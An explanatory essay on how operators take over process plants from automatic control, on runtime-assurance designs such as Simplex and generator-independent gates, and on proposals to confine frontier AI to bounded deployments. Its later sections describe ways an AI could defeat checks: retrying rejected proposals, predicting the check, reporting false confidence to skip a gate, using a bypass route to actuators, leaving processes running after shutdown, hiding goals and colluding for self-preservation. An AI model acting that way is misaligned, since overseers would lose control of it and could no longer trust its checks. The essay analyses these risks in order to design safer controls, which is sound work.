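# AI that people can take over as they would a process plant, and whether frontier AI could be limited to such uses

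## How people take over a process plant from its controls

Refineries, chemical works and power stations run under automatic control nearly all the time, but an operator who distrusts a controller can switch it off and run the plant on simpler controllers or by hand. Takeover here means that people, or a simpler controller, take charge of a system from its automatic controller. (Writers on AI risk often use the word for the reverse, machines taking charge from people.) The fallback is how the plant is then run or stopped. Companies now use AI in control systems and in many other jobs, and some people who worry about the most capable models would confine them to jobs where takeover stays possible. Takeover works in a plant mostly because of how engineers arrange the controls, so judging that idea requires some knowledge of the arrangement.

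### The layers of control on a distillation column

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises through a stack of trays, and a water-cooled condenser at the top turns it back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as product, and the rest, called reflux, runs back down the column. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated ten-tray column, fed by a small reactor, that separates acetone from isopropyl alcohol. It specifies the whole plant, including its alarms. The plant is hypothetical, but its controls follow conventional design.

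At the bottom are valves, pumps and sensors. Above them sit eight regulatory loops, five of them on the column. A regulatory loop is a small controller with one measurement, one thing to adjust, and a setpoint, the target value it has to hold. One loop holds the column's pressure by adjusting the cooling water; another holds the top tray's temperature by adjusting the reflux. Once a minute each loop computes its output:

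u = b + K·e + I

Here e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, K sets how strongly the loop reacts to that gap, I accumulates past gaps, and b is the normal output. The formula contains no model of the plant and no forecast, yet it handles ordinary disturbances. When Vyas and Mercangöz made the cooling water 3 degrees warmer, the pressure loop opened its valve from about 60% to 69%, and the pressure deviated by at most 0.011 bar.

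A loop can also take its setpoint from a slower loop. In an example from *PID is the future of Advanced Control* (Skogestad, 2026), a column's composition controller sets the target for a temperature controller, which sets the target for a flow controller, which moves the valve. Their response times are 25 minutes, 150 seconds and 15 seconds, respectively. Each controller should be at least four times slower than the one beneath it, and often ten times, or the two start to interfere with each other. This separation also helps people take over, because the fast loops can keep holding a target after the slow layer above them stops running.

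Larger plants often add a supervisory optimizer above the control loops. This is usually a model predictive controller, software that uses a model of how each adjustment affects each measurement to choose setpoints for the loops. A plant tends to be most profitable when run close to some limit. In *Switching off*, Boder, a consultant who installs such systems, describes software that pushes a unit up against its limits every minute of the day, better than the best operator could. Skogestad is less impressed and thinks the technique mainly suits large plants that can afford the upkeep.

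The supervisory layer is also an obvious place for a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training rather than rules written by engineers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, places predictive machine learning on the plant's operating levels and language models mostly in the business offices. It advises that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

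Operators watch all this through alarms. The simulated plant has 22, set to go off before the plant reaches the limits enforced by a separate safety system of eleven interlocks. An interlock is a simple, independent device or rule that blocks an action or shuts equipment down at a fixed limit. The column normally runs at 1.0 bar; at 1.35 bar an interlock stops the feed, the reactor's heating and outflow, and the steam, and opens the cooling water fully. This is meant to bring the plant to a safe state, in which it can stand without harm while people work out what went wrong.

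A control loop issues a command, the supervisory layer may change it, and an active interlock overrides both. The equipment may still fail to carry out the final command, for example because a valve is jammed. Interlocks resemble runtime assurance but are older and cruder. In runtime assurance, a system checks a controller's actions while the controller runs and switches to a trusted fallback when those actions are not known to be safe.

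### Switching the optimizer off

Suppose the optimizer's model is out of date and it keeps setting the steam flow too high. The operator turns the optimizer off at the panel, and it stops sending setpoints. Normally, the loops keep the last setpoints they received, and the alarms and interlocks work as before. The operator then enters new setpoints, probably a little further from the limits, and the plant earns somewhat less. If one of the loops looks wrong too, the operator can put that loop in manual and set its output directly. The plant's manual baseline is a tested way of running it like this, together with the people and skills needed to do so.

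Handing control back to the automatic controller takes some care, because the controller would jerk the valve if it started from an out-of-date valve position. In the simulated plant, each loop resets its accumulated term to I = u(manual) − b − K·e at the switch, which makes the first automatic command equal to the operator's last manual one. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. MathWorks, which sells control-design software, recommends an equivalent method for predictive controllers, in which the controller keeps reading the plant's measurements and the operator's valve signal during manual control so that it restarts from the right valve setting.

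Takeover can also happen with nobody at the panel. Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual*, which covers a field instrument with a built-in control loop, describes how the loop switches to a preset mode when the supervising computer fails.

Operators take over so routinely that Boder's article is about how to stop them. They switch optimizers off because the model has drifted, a limit they care about is missing, a shift missed the training, or they like running the unit themselves. At one refinery, Boder found an optimizer that had been idle for quite a while because the operators had gradually taken over, narrowing the ranges it could work in until it had no room left to optimize. Boder wants the software left on, but accepts that operators have the final say on most sites and can go back to manual in a major disturbance. CISA and its partners likewise ask that any process using AI be able to revert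 to traditional automation or manual control.

### Process safety time

Whether a person can serve as the fallback depends on how fast things go wrong. Process safety time is the period between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. That is the definition in the international standard IEC 61508, which the equipment users' association EEMUA reproduces in EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it with a division:

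process safety time = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change

They measure time from the alarm rather than the failure, which is fairer to operators because nobody responds to a fault before something reports it.

When safety depends on an alarm, industry guidance recommends giving the operator at least twenty to thirty minutes to detect the problem, understand it, decide and act. Akintoye and Harrow's example is a xylene column whose pressure is normally 0.6 bar above atmospheric. The alarm sounds at 0.9 bar and the vessel's design limit is 5.3. If a valve blocks the vapour leaving the top, the operator has twenty minutes between the alarm and the design limit only if the pressure rises no faster than 0.22 bar a minute. In the simulation it rose much faster. An overheating compressor and a column running dry at the bottom also left too little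 time. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm could not count as a layer of safety in any of the three cases.

Vyas and Mercangöz injected faults into a simulated plant, let nobody intervene, and recorded when the interlocks stopped the plant. The time until shutdown varied considerably, even within this one small installation.

| Fault | Minutes from fault to plant stop |
|---|---|
| Reflux pump stops | 7 |
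| Distillate pump stops | 12 |
| Condenser loses most of its cooling | 13 |
| Reflux drum leaks | 36 |
| Bottoms pump stops | 39 |
| Feed pump stops | 71 |
| Reactor pressure sensor reads low | 188 |

These times are measured to a shutdown rather than to any harm, so they understate the process safety time. Still, an operator who wants to keep the plant running has over an hour in one case and seven minutes in another. In a separate test, the monitoring software took two minutes to confirm that the reflux pump had failed, a fault that is easily fixed by starting the standby pump. More time might not have helped when condenser cooling was lost, because the researchers found no single operator-level action that rescued any of the four scenarios with that fault.

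*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Manual shutdown is adequate if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If such a response can't be built and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

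Regulators give human responders limited credit even when there is time to respond. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), allows an alarm plus an operator's response to count as cutting a risk by a factor of up to ten under the lighter regime. A plant that claims more has to treat the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety system under the stricter engineering standard. So for fast faults the real fallback is the interlock, which stops the plant and gives people time to think.

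### Bainbridge's ironies

Extra time doesn't help much if the operator no longer knows what to do. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants and flight decks. Her argument starts with the observation that designers automate the parts of a job they can specify. This leaves the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

People are bad at monitoring displays on which little happens. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention to such a display for more than about half an hour. Alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, and somebody must notice when the alarms break. Good automation also hides faults. A control loop that keeps correcting for a slowly developing fault holds the measurement steady until it can correct no further, and by then the fault may be impossible to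 control.

Taking over is harder still. A practised operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and in few steps, while someone out of practice overshoots, sets it swinging, and cannot tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. With disuse, operators also lose their knowledge of the process and their picture of what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators used to build that picture by coming in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Operators have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they have less. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

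She recommended that operators control the process by hand for part of every shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator, though a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Because people step in least often when automation works well, the most successful systems may need the most spending on operator training. At one plant she knew, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She uses the example to show operators' pride in their skill, but these operators were presumably also in good practice.

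The paper argues from the psychology of its day and does not measure how much skill operators lose over years of reliable automation. Still, CISA and its partners list the loss of manual skills among the risks of AI in plants.

### What makes takeover possible

Six features do the work in the cases above.

1. The state of the plant is measurable. Temperatures, pressures and levels tell the operator most of what matters. At the Buncefield oil depot in England a tank's level sensor failed, so the high-level alarm never sounded; the independent cut-off switch failed too, and the tank overflowed and exploded.
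2. The limits are known. Engineers can state the operating envelope, the range of measured conditions within which the plant is safe, and put alarms and interlocks at its edges.
3. There is a safe state. The column can stop. An aircraft in flight cannot, as Bainbridge notes, and somebody or something has to keep it stable.
4. There is enough time, either because the process is slow or because an interlock acts first.
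5. A baseline works without the controller: loops that hold setpoints on their own, and people who can still run the unit.
6. The controller has no other route by which to act. In the simulated plant the supervisory layer can change permitted setpoints and start standby equipment, but it cannot alter the trip limits or bypass an interlock. Once the operator disconnects it, it has no second way to reach the valves.

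A general-purpose agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out many kinds of action in open-ended tasks, may lack all of these. No short list of measurements describes the state of a software project or a negotiation, and nobody has worked out the limits within which an agent can safely work on one. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may do more damage than letting it finish. Time is a mixed case. In the blog post *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen grants that office work seldom demands a response within seconds, but points out that people supervising software agents must approve mostly correct plans of a hundred lines or more, fast enough to keep up with the machine. The baseline is lost if the staff who used to do the work have left or are out of practice. An agent that can run code and use passwords may also have started other programs or opened other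 accounts, which remain active after somebody closes its window.

Some uses of AI are bounded deployments, which have a fixed task, a short list of possible actions, a known operating envelope and a fallback that does not need the AI. A learned controller that adjusts a column's setpoints within fixed ranges, with ordinary control loops and interlocks beneath it, would qualify. The dispute is over whether to limit frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, to bounded deployments. Some people want this restriction, some expect it to fail, and some think it is unnecessary.

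## The engineering case: a simple check can bound a controller nobody understands

The interlock stops the simulated column at 1.35 bar whether a valve has jammed, an operator has made a mistake or a learned controller has picked a bad setpoint, because it responds only to the pressure. The technical case for extending plant practice to AI builds on this. If engineers know which conditions a trusted fallback can recover from, and can switch to it before the system leaves those conditions, they can leave almost anything in charge the rest of the time. They don't need to understand the controller, and their safety argument gets no weaker when a more capable one replaces it. Engineers have worked on this idea since the 1990s, and a 2026 theorem gives fairly exact conditions for when it holds.

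### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, the best-known version, came out of a problem with factory upgrades. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality. The line manager wouldn't install it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had brought the process down. Sha and colleagues wanted plants to be able to run new control software without trusting it first. In one of their demonstrations, a computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members rewrote the software and put in any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades*,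 applied the design to a machine that deposits thin films in chip making.

A Simplex system has an untrusted controller, a trusted fallback, and decision logic that chooses between them. In a 2001 article on the idea, Sha calls the untrusted controller the high-performance subsystem and the fallback the high-assurance subsystem. The high-performance subsystem can be as complicated as its designers like, and may be a neural network. The fallback is a simple, conventional controller. Engineers put stability ahead of performance when they design it, and then check it thoroughly. Crenshaw (2008) takes Sha's article as a starting point in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*.

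In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Programmers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast one they can't verify. They run the fast one in a compartment where it can reorder the items but can't add, delete or change any. A short piece of verified code then goes through the list once to check that it is in order. If the answer is wrong or late, the slow program does the job. The output is always correct, whatever does the sorting inside the compartment, and Sha notes that this could even be a person working by hand. The method works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

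Control commands are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a particular valve movement is the right one. Sha argues that nobody has to, because a command of unknown quality is safe to carry out as long as it leaves the system in a state from which the fallback can still recover. One of his examples of an unverifiable component is a hospital patient who can press a button for more morphine. The pump has to be safe whatever the patient does, even though the patient is far more intelligent than the pump.

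So the main engineering job is to find the states from which the fallback can recover. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the 2001 article, goes through the method. Engineers start from the plant's limits, such as a maximum temperature or speed. They can't simply switch at the limit, just as a driver can't avoid a wall by braking right in front of it. They need a smaller set inside the limits, the recovery region, from which the fallback will keep the system within limits and bring it back to its setpoint. One way to find such a set is to look for a function

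V(x) = xᵀPx

where x is the list of gaps between the plant's measurements and their targets, and P is a table of weights. Engineers choose P so that V always falls while the fallback is in control. The states with V below some constant c form an ellipsoid, and a system that starts inside it can't get out, since V would have to rise. The engineers take the largest ellipsoid that fits within the limits. While the plant runs, the decision logic predicts where the next command would lead. If that is still inside the region the command goes through, and otherwise the fallback takes over.

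This mathematics requires a decent model of the plant. Foo notes that chemical processes typically lack a precise one, so engineers may have to map the recovery region by experiment.

Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and specific to the aircraft, while a secondary controller uses the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should fly the aircraft only in conditions where the older laws could keep it stable.

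Two variants are common. A safety filter leaves the untrusted controller in charge but alters an unsafe command by the smallest amount that makes it safe, usually by solving an optimization problem at each step. Shielding, which comes from reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and reward), divides the system into discrete states and permits only actions known to be safe in each. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, prefer Simplex for small onboard computers because a filter can switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set, which wears out the equipment, and its optimization may not finish in time.

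### The switch point for a heated tank

In an invented example of the switching rule, a tank of liquid must stay below 90°C. A learned controller that nobody understands sets the heater, which can add at most 2°C a minute. Once a minute, a simple device reads the temperature and either leaves the controller running or switches to the fallback, automatic cooling. The sensor may be off by 1°C, and the temperature can rise another 3°C after cooling starts before it falls.

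The device has to assume the worst on each count:

switch point = 90 − 1 (sensor error) − 2 (heating until the next check) − 3 (rise after cooling starts) = 84°C

If the reading is just under 84, the liquid may actually be just under 85. The controller can heat it to just under 87 in the minute before the next check, and it peaks just under 90 after the cooling starts. The cooling has to start at once if the reading is 84 or more.

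The calculation depends on the controller only through the heater it commands. The switch point would be 84°C whether the controller were a thermostat, a neural network or a system trying to boil the tank. A better controller may make more product below 84°C, but it can't heat the liquid above 90°C.

The sum is sensitive to everything else, however.

| Arrangement | Switch point |
|---|---|
| As described | 84°C |
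| Sensor may be 5°C off | 80°C |
| Device checks every 5 minutes | 76°C |
| A person starts the cooling, which takes 10 more minutes | 64°C |
| The same person, but the heater can add only 0.5°C a minute | 80.5°C |

If a person needs ten minutes to take over, the heater can add another 20°C in that time. If the reaction in the tank only runs properly above 70°C, a switch point of 64°C makes the plant useless, and the owner will either automate the fallback or ignore the rule. A smaller heater would also solve the problem. Engineers get most of their safety margin by limiting what the equipment can do and how fast, which they can do without knowing anything about the controller.

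### Retries defeat a check on each proposal

The device on the tank compares one reading with one number, but many proposed checks are statistical. A second model or a simulation scores each proposed action and allows those that look safe, with a measured error rate. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show that this common arrangement gives much less protection than its error rate suggests. They call whatever proposes the actions a generator. It might be a learned controller like the one that ran a butadiene column at the Japanese company ENEOS, or a language model that supervises a distillation column.

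In their example every available action happens to be unsafe, and the check wrongly approves each one with a probability of 5%. The generator submits a proposal, gets a rejection, submits another, and carries out the first one that passes. After k independent tries, the chance that an unsafe action has got through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

This comes to 40% for 10 tries and 92% for 50. Even a generator that isn't malicious can get many tries, because planners routinely retry after a rejection, and developers routinely have a model produce many candidates and keep the best.

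The formula assumes that the check's errors are independent. If the check makes the same mistake on every proposal, retries add no risk and the total stays at 5%. If its errors never coincide, the risk is k times 5%, which reaches 100% at 20 tries. An engineer who knows only the 5% figure can't tell which case applies.

Allowing ten tries and tightening the error rate on each to 0.5% would bring the worst case back down to 5%, but only if the generator really is limited to ten. A generator that can predict the check's results can try out proposals internally and submit only one that will pass. The check would then receive a single proposal, however many the generator had tried.

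### A guarantee for any controller

Wan and colleagues change the order of operations by having the gate compute the whole set of permitted actions from the plant's measurements before checking whether the generator's proposal is in it. If it is, the proposal goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

An action is viable if it keeps the plant within its limits and leaves the fallback able to recover. The gate fails at a given moment if the set of actions it permits includes even one that is not viable. The central theorem is that, against the worst possible generator, the probability of carrying out a nonviable proposal equals the probability that the gate fails.

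Only actions in the permitted set can go ahead, so the probability that a nonviable action goes ahead is at most the probability that the set contains one. A generator with access to the true state of the plant, the noise in every sensor and the contents of the set could reach that limit by picking a nonviable action whenever the set contains one. The limit that holds for all generators can therefore be lowered only by making the gate's sets more reliable.

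The device on the tank already works like this. Below a reading of 84°C, its set contains every heater setting. At 84°C and above, the set contains none, and the cooling starts. As long as the sensor's error stays within 1°C, the set never includes a bad setting, so the controller gains nothing by trying a thousand proposals a second.

For a whole run, the theorem limits the chance of breaking a limit to

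P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

Here α_t bounds the chance that the gate fails at check t, T is the number of checks, and η is the risk that remains in the engineers' advance proof that the fallback works. With one check a minute and a one-in-a-million risk at each, the sum reaches 0.0014 after a day and about 0.53 after a year, by which point the guarantee is worth very little.

Wan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping chance out of the gate's own calculation. The gate should estimate a range of states that the plant might be in, and permit only actions that are viable in every one of them. If it does this by a fixed calculation, the bound becomes

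P(violation) ≤ Γ + η

where Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the estimated range during the entire run. Getting a small Γ takes proper statistics. If 13 measurements each have a separate 95% range and their errors are independent, the chance that all 13 ranges are right at once is only 51%.

Neither bound depends on the generator. Its owner can retrain or replace it in the middle of a run without changing the safety argument. A bad generator makes more proposals outside the set, so the plant spends more time on its fallback and earns less. This result is stronger than the older Simplex guarantee, which Wan and colleagues recover as the special case with one proposal per step, perfect knowledge of the plant's state and a fixed switching rule.

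By the theorem, a sound gate is sufficient for safety if the conditions below also hold. The theorem does not establish that a sound gate is necessary, because the equality concerns whether a nonviable action goes ahead, and a plant may survive such an action by luck or for reasons that the engineers' analysis missed.

### No other route to the actuators

The most important condition, which Wan and colleagues call the no-bypass rule, is that the generator can act only through the gate. If the generator can write directly to an actuator with probability p, the chance of a violation is at least p times the rate at which it picks nonviable actions, and nothing in the theory limits that rate. If the chance of a bypass is 1% and the generator would misuse it every time, the risk is at least 1%, however good the gate is.

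Engineers saw this early. In the 1995 design by Sha and colleagues, when a safety unit is used, all of an untrusted program's communication outside its own module has to go through that unit. Otherwise the unit could not lock the program into a safe state. The morphine pump can be bypassed, because it can limit its own doses but can't do anything about morphine that a visitor brings in.

A bypass can also be hidden in the rules. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gate that skips its check when the generator reports high confidence. An adversarial generator will always report high confidence. But using the generator's suggestions to shorten the list of permitted actions is harmless, because every action left on the list is already certified.

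A second source of heat would be enough to push the tank past the peak the engineers calculated. Suppose the controller can also open a steam valve that they left out of the calculation, and the two sources together add 4°C a minute. A reading just under 84°C can then lead to a peak of nearly 92°C, even if the cooling works as before.

The other conditions are less dramatic but still matter. The engineers' proof that the fallback works has to hold for every generator, including one that steers the plant into awkward states beforehand. The generator's random choices must be independent of the gate's. The sets must also meet a technical condition, which always holds when the list of actions is finite. Wan and colleagues take the rules for which actions are viable as given, although working out those rules is much of the work in practice.

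The theorem also covers only one gate on one path to the equipment. With several gates on separate channels, the information one gate needs can depend on what happens at another, and the calculation has to be redone. A distillation column can meet the single-gate condition because its supervisory layer sends setpoints to a few loops. An AI agent with a browser, an email account and the ability to run code has several channels, so the theorem does not apply to it as it stands unless one gate covers them all.

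### Poor sensors

A gate can only rule out dangers that its measurements reveal. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on this as well. Suppose the temperature sensor on the tank has become coated with scale, so that liquid at 80°C and liquid at 86°C give similar readings. At 80 another minute of full heat is fine. At 86 it is not, because 86 + 2 + 3 is 91, although cooling that starts immediately still works. For any gate,

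α + β + δ ≥ 1

- α is the chance, when the tank is at 86°C, that the gate's permitted set contains an unsafe action.
- β is the chance, when the tank is at 80°C, that the gate refuses full heat although it would be safe.
- δ measures how well the readings separate the two cases, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if the readings always tell them apart. Formally, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two cases give to any event the gate can observe.

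If the cases look identical, a gate limited to a risk α of 1% must refuse safe heating at least 99% of the time. At δ = 0.5 it must refuse at least 49% of the time, and at δ = 0.9 at least 9%. This is because a gate that permits full heat with probability 1 − β in the cool tank will permit it with probability at least 1 − β − δ in the hot one, since it receives almost the same evidence.

Greater intelligence doesn't help here, and taking more readings doesn't either if the sensor doesn't respond to the difference at all. If the sensor responds weakly and the noise is ordinary random noise, more readings improve detection at best in proportion to the square root of their number.

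Engineers can still run the tank safely. They may be able to show in advance that the liquid can't reach 86°C in this phase of the process. The gate can also allow only actions that are safe in both cases, which here means any setting that heats the liquid by less than 1°C a minute. If no action is safe in both, the fallback takes over. The owner can also buy a second sensor.

So a sensor that engineers know to be poor reduces production before it reduces safety. The danger is a sensor that is worse than they believe. No allowance for ordinary measurement error would have covered the failed level sensor at Buncefield. The guarantee depends on Γ, and nobody can calculate a valid Γ for a fault they haven't thought of.

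### Limits that miss the real hazard

A gate enforces the limits people have written down. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested what happens when those limits are about the wrong thing. A simulated car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget. The car received faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a checkpoint. These commands did not necessarily cause a crash.

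A standard Simplex monitor, which checked for collisions and unsafe driving, detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The car completed its mission 44% of the time, the same as with no monitor. Tsai and Hariri then added the mission's requirements to the check and had it predict several steps ahead. This version detected 59% of the faults, raised mission success to 73%, and cut the rate of entering restricted areas from 31% to 15%. A version that checked the mission's requirements without predicting ahead detected 41% of the faults but left the success rate at 44%, because it often intervened too late to save the mission.

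The result supports both sides. If engineers can state the missing limit and predict when the system will cross it, they can add it to the gate, and the safety argument still applies. But someone has to think of the limit first, and even with the right rules a quarter of the missions failed. Decades of accidents have shown which limits matter on a distillation column, but there is no comparable list of limits for open-ended office work.

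*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending Simplex to machines that use foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots. A model would turn what a vehicle or drone perceives into an explicit description of objects, positions and relations, which ordinary software could check against written rules. The model would not control the machine directly, and a verified controller would be ready to take over.

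This gives the gate something to check, but the check is only as reliable as the description. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that information can be lost each time the system translates between sensor data, description and physical action, and that better perception alone can't remove the uncertainty. They propose that a component report "unknown" when its confidence is low or it is outside the conditions it was built for, so that the rest of the system can respond. This would not catch a component that is wrong but reports high confidence.

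### Fallbacks that are unsafe in some states

Simplex depends on the fallback, and every fallback fails from some states. In the tank, for example, starting the cooling at 88°C is too late. By definition, the recovery region contains only states from which the fallback works, but this is guaranteed only for the system as the engineers' equations describe it.

Jäger and colleagues measured the difference between the equations and a real machine. They built a Simplex controller for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path on a pavement, then deliberately reversed the main controller's steering. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety analysis, looking ahead by one control step, or 0.05 seconds, was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 metres of its path. The same setting failed badly on the physical robot.

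| How far ahead the check looked | Largest deviation of the physical robot |
|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.7 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip. A longer look-ahead makes the check switch sooner, and at 0.75 seconds the robot stayed within the limit in every test. Jäger and colleagues also ran the robot with a controller they had trained to imitate example driving, using a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. Excluding the first and last blocks of the route, the robot stayed within about 0.4 metres of its path.

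The approach worked on real hardware, but the proof covered only the equations, and researchers had to find the extra margin by experiment. That is acceptable for a small robot that they can let run off a path a few dozen times. Chemical companies can't let tanks overheat to find their margins, so they would need good simulators or very cautious allowances.

The remaining violations at half a second happened only when the robot had two fallbacks to choose from, a slower one that could recover from larger deviations and a faster one with a smaller safe region. In these cases, the system had gone straight to the faster fallback during a recovery. Each fallback worked without violations when tested on its own at that setting, so engineers also have to verify how the system chooses between them.

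A fallback can also fail along with the controller it is meant to replace. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) points out that drawing the fallback as a separate box does not show that it is independent. Engineers have to check whether the two share sensors, power supplies, processors, memory or communication lines, whether the decision logic detects trouble early enough, and whether the fallback can hold the system in its safe set. A power cut that stops the tank's cooling pump might not matter if it also stops an electric heater, but it would matter a great deal if the heat came from the reaction itself.

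### Excessive caution

All these allowances add up, and a gate that assumes the worst about everything may allow too little useful work. *Synergistic Simplex*, by Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha (2026), shows how serious this problem can be. In its simulations, a car's learned vision system failed to notice a parked obstacle. A separate safety layer used laser measurements and a conventional algorithm that is guaranteed to detect objects above a certain height at a given distance. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs with the learned system alone, and adding the safety layer prevented every crash.

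When the obstacle was in the next lane, there was no collision to prevent. But the safety layer couldn't distinguish between lanes and kept making emergency stops, so the car finished its route in one run out of ten. Bansal and colleagues then let the safety layer use the learned system's estimate of where the lanes were. With this change, the car eased off for obstacles in the next lane and braked hard only for those that seemed to be in its own. It finished seven runs out of ten, still without a collision.

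Bansal and colleagues feed the output of an unverified system, lane detection, into the safety layer, which Simplex seems meant to rule out. They argue that lane detection does not depend on obstacle detection, so a fault in one need not corrupt the other, and that a car that can't find its lane is unsafe anyway. They prove that the safety layer must not use any output on which the learned obstacle detector depends, because a single fault could then disable both. If lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, however, the new design is more likely to crash than the old one. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles don't move towards the car.

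They also tested a version in which the safety layer responded to a rejected plan by sending back the violated constraint and letting the planner try again before braking. In a different simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane, where an immediate emergency stop would have ended the trip. Retrying is harmless here because Bansal and colleagues assume the check never approves an unsafe action. If the check were wrong 5% of the time, retries would bring back the problem that Wan and colleagues describe.

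Better fallbacks also give the main controller a little more room. When Jäger and colleagues combined their two fallbacks in the idealised simulation, the main controller could drift an average of 0.44 metres off the path before a fallback took over, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for either one alone. The gain is modest, and the safety analysis took a laptop about 100 minutes for each fallback setting, for a robot described by just two numbers, its distance from the path and its heading error.

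## The case for keeping frontier AI to bounded deployments

No safety proof like the one for gates covers a general-purpose agent that acts through many channels. Some researchers conclude that people should use the most capable models only where such a proof, or at least a tested fallback, exists. Their proposals sound alike but would permit quite different uses.

### Three ways to restrict a model

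An AI system can be made narrow by training it only on data about its task. For example, a water company that wants AI to run its pumps could train a model on just flows, reservoir levels and demand. The model might schedule the pumps better than any engineer, but it would contain no information about computer networks or how to persuade people.

The company could instead buy a general frontier model and let it choose among six pump settings, with ordinary control loops and interlocks underneath. This use is narrow because of what the model is permitted to do. The model may be able to write software or argue a legal case, but in this job it has no means of doing either.

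A third kind of rule would allow both arrangements and ban only systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Under this rule the company could also have a general model that only answers engineers' questions, or a mediocre general agent that sorts the post. The company could not hand its affairs to an unsupervised agent with expert skills in many fields.

The differences between narrow training and permissions matter most when something goes wrong. Suppose a contractor connects the pump controller to the internet by mistake. A model trained on pump data can't do much with the connection, while a general model limited only by permissions can use it for anything it knows how to do. Narrow training therefore still gives some protection after someone bypasses the permissions. Permissions are more convenient, though, because one model can fill thousands of roles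 and an engineer can change its list of allowed actions in an afternoon.

The ban on the combination ensures only that at least one of the three properties is weak. It doesn't give the company a particular fallback, so somebody still has to work out how to run the pumps without the system. The general adviser isn't a bounded deployment, because it has no fixed task.

### Narrow agents behind a guardrail

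The most detailed account of how to narrow an agent comes from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed modern neural networks. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions a system can take.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program has it, because it prefers winning to losing.
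- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act to pose a serious risk of escaping human control, so removing any one of the three would eliminate most of that risk. A narrow agent has goals, but its intelligence covers only one field. Developers can build one by training it on a limited dataset, or by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a general model with no goals of its own write the training examples. If the field does not involve skills such as hacking and persuasion, the agent could be superhuman at its job and still unable to escape by itself. Developers can also limit its actions, for example to driving a car or running a drug-discovery robot.

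The next layer is a guardrail, a second AI that checks each proposed action. Bengio and colleagues want to use a "Scientist AI", which estimates how likely statements are to be true and pursues no goals. Safety instructions are often ambiguous, so the guardrail would first list the plausible readings of an instruction. It would then estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and block the action if that probability is above a threshold. A simpler AI that stays within narrower bounds might then take over.

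This resembles Simplex but differs greatly in how capable the safeguard must be. The interlock on the distillation column is far simpler than any controller above it, and engineers can test it thoroughly. Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, because a more capable agent might get round it. The guardrail also scores proposals one at a time, an arrangement that retries can defeat. In the short term they would build it by adapting existing language models, which they admit are not perfectly reliable. They also say more research is needed to establish whether even the full version could guarantee safety against a powerful agent that hides its goals.

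Their main worry about narrow agents is collusion. Suppose one system can write software and another is good at persuading people. If both try to preserve themselves, and both would do better by cooperating at people's expense, then it is rational for them to cooperate even if nobody programmed them to. Together they would have skills that the developers had deliberately kept apart. A narrow system might also find a way to create a more capable version of itself.

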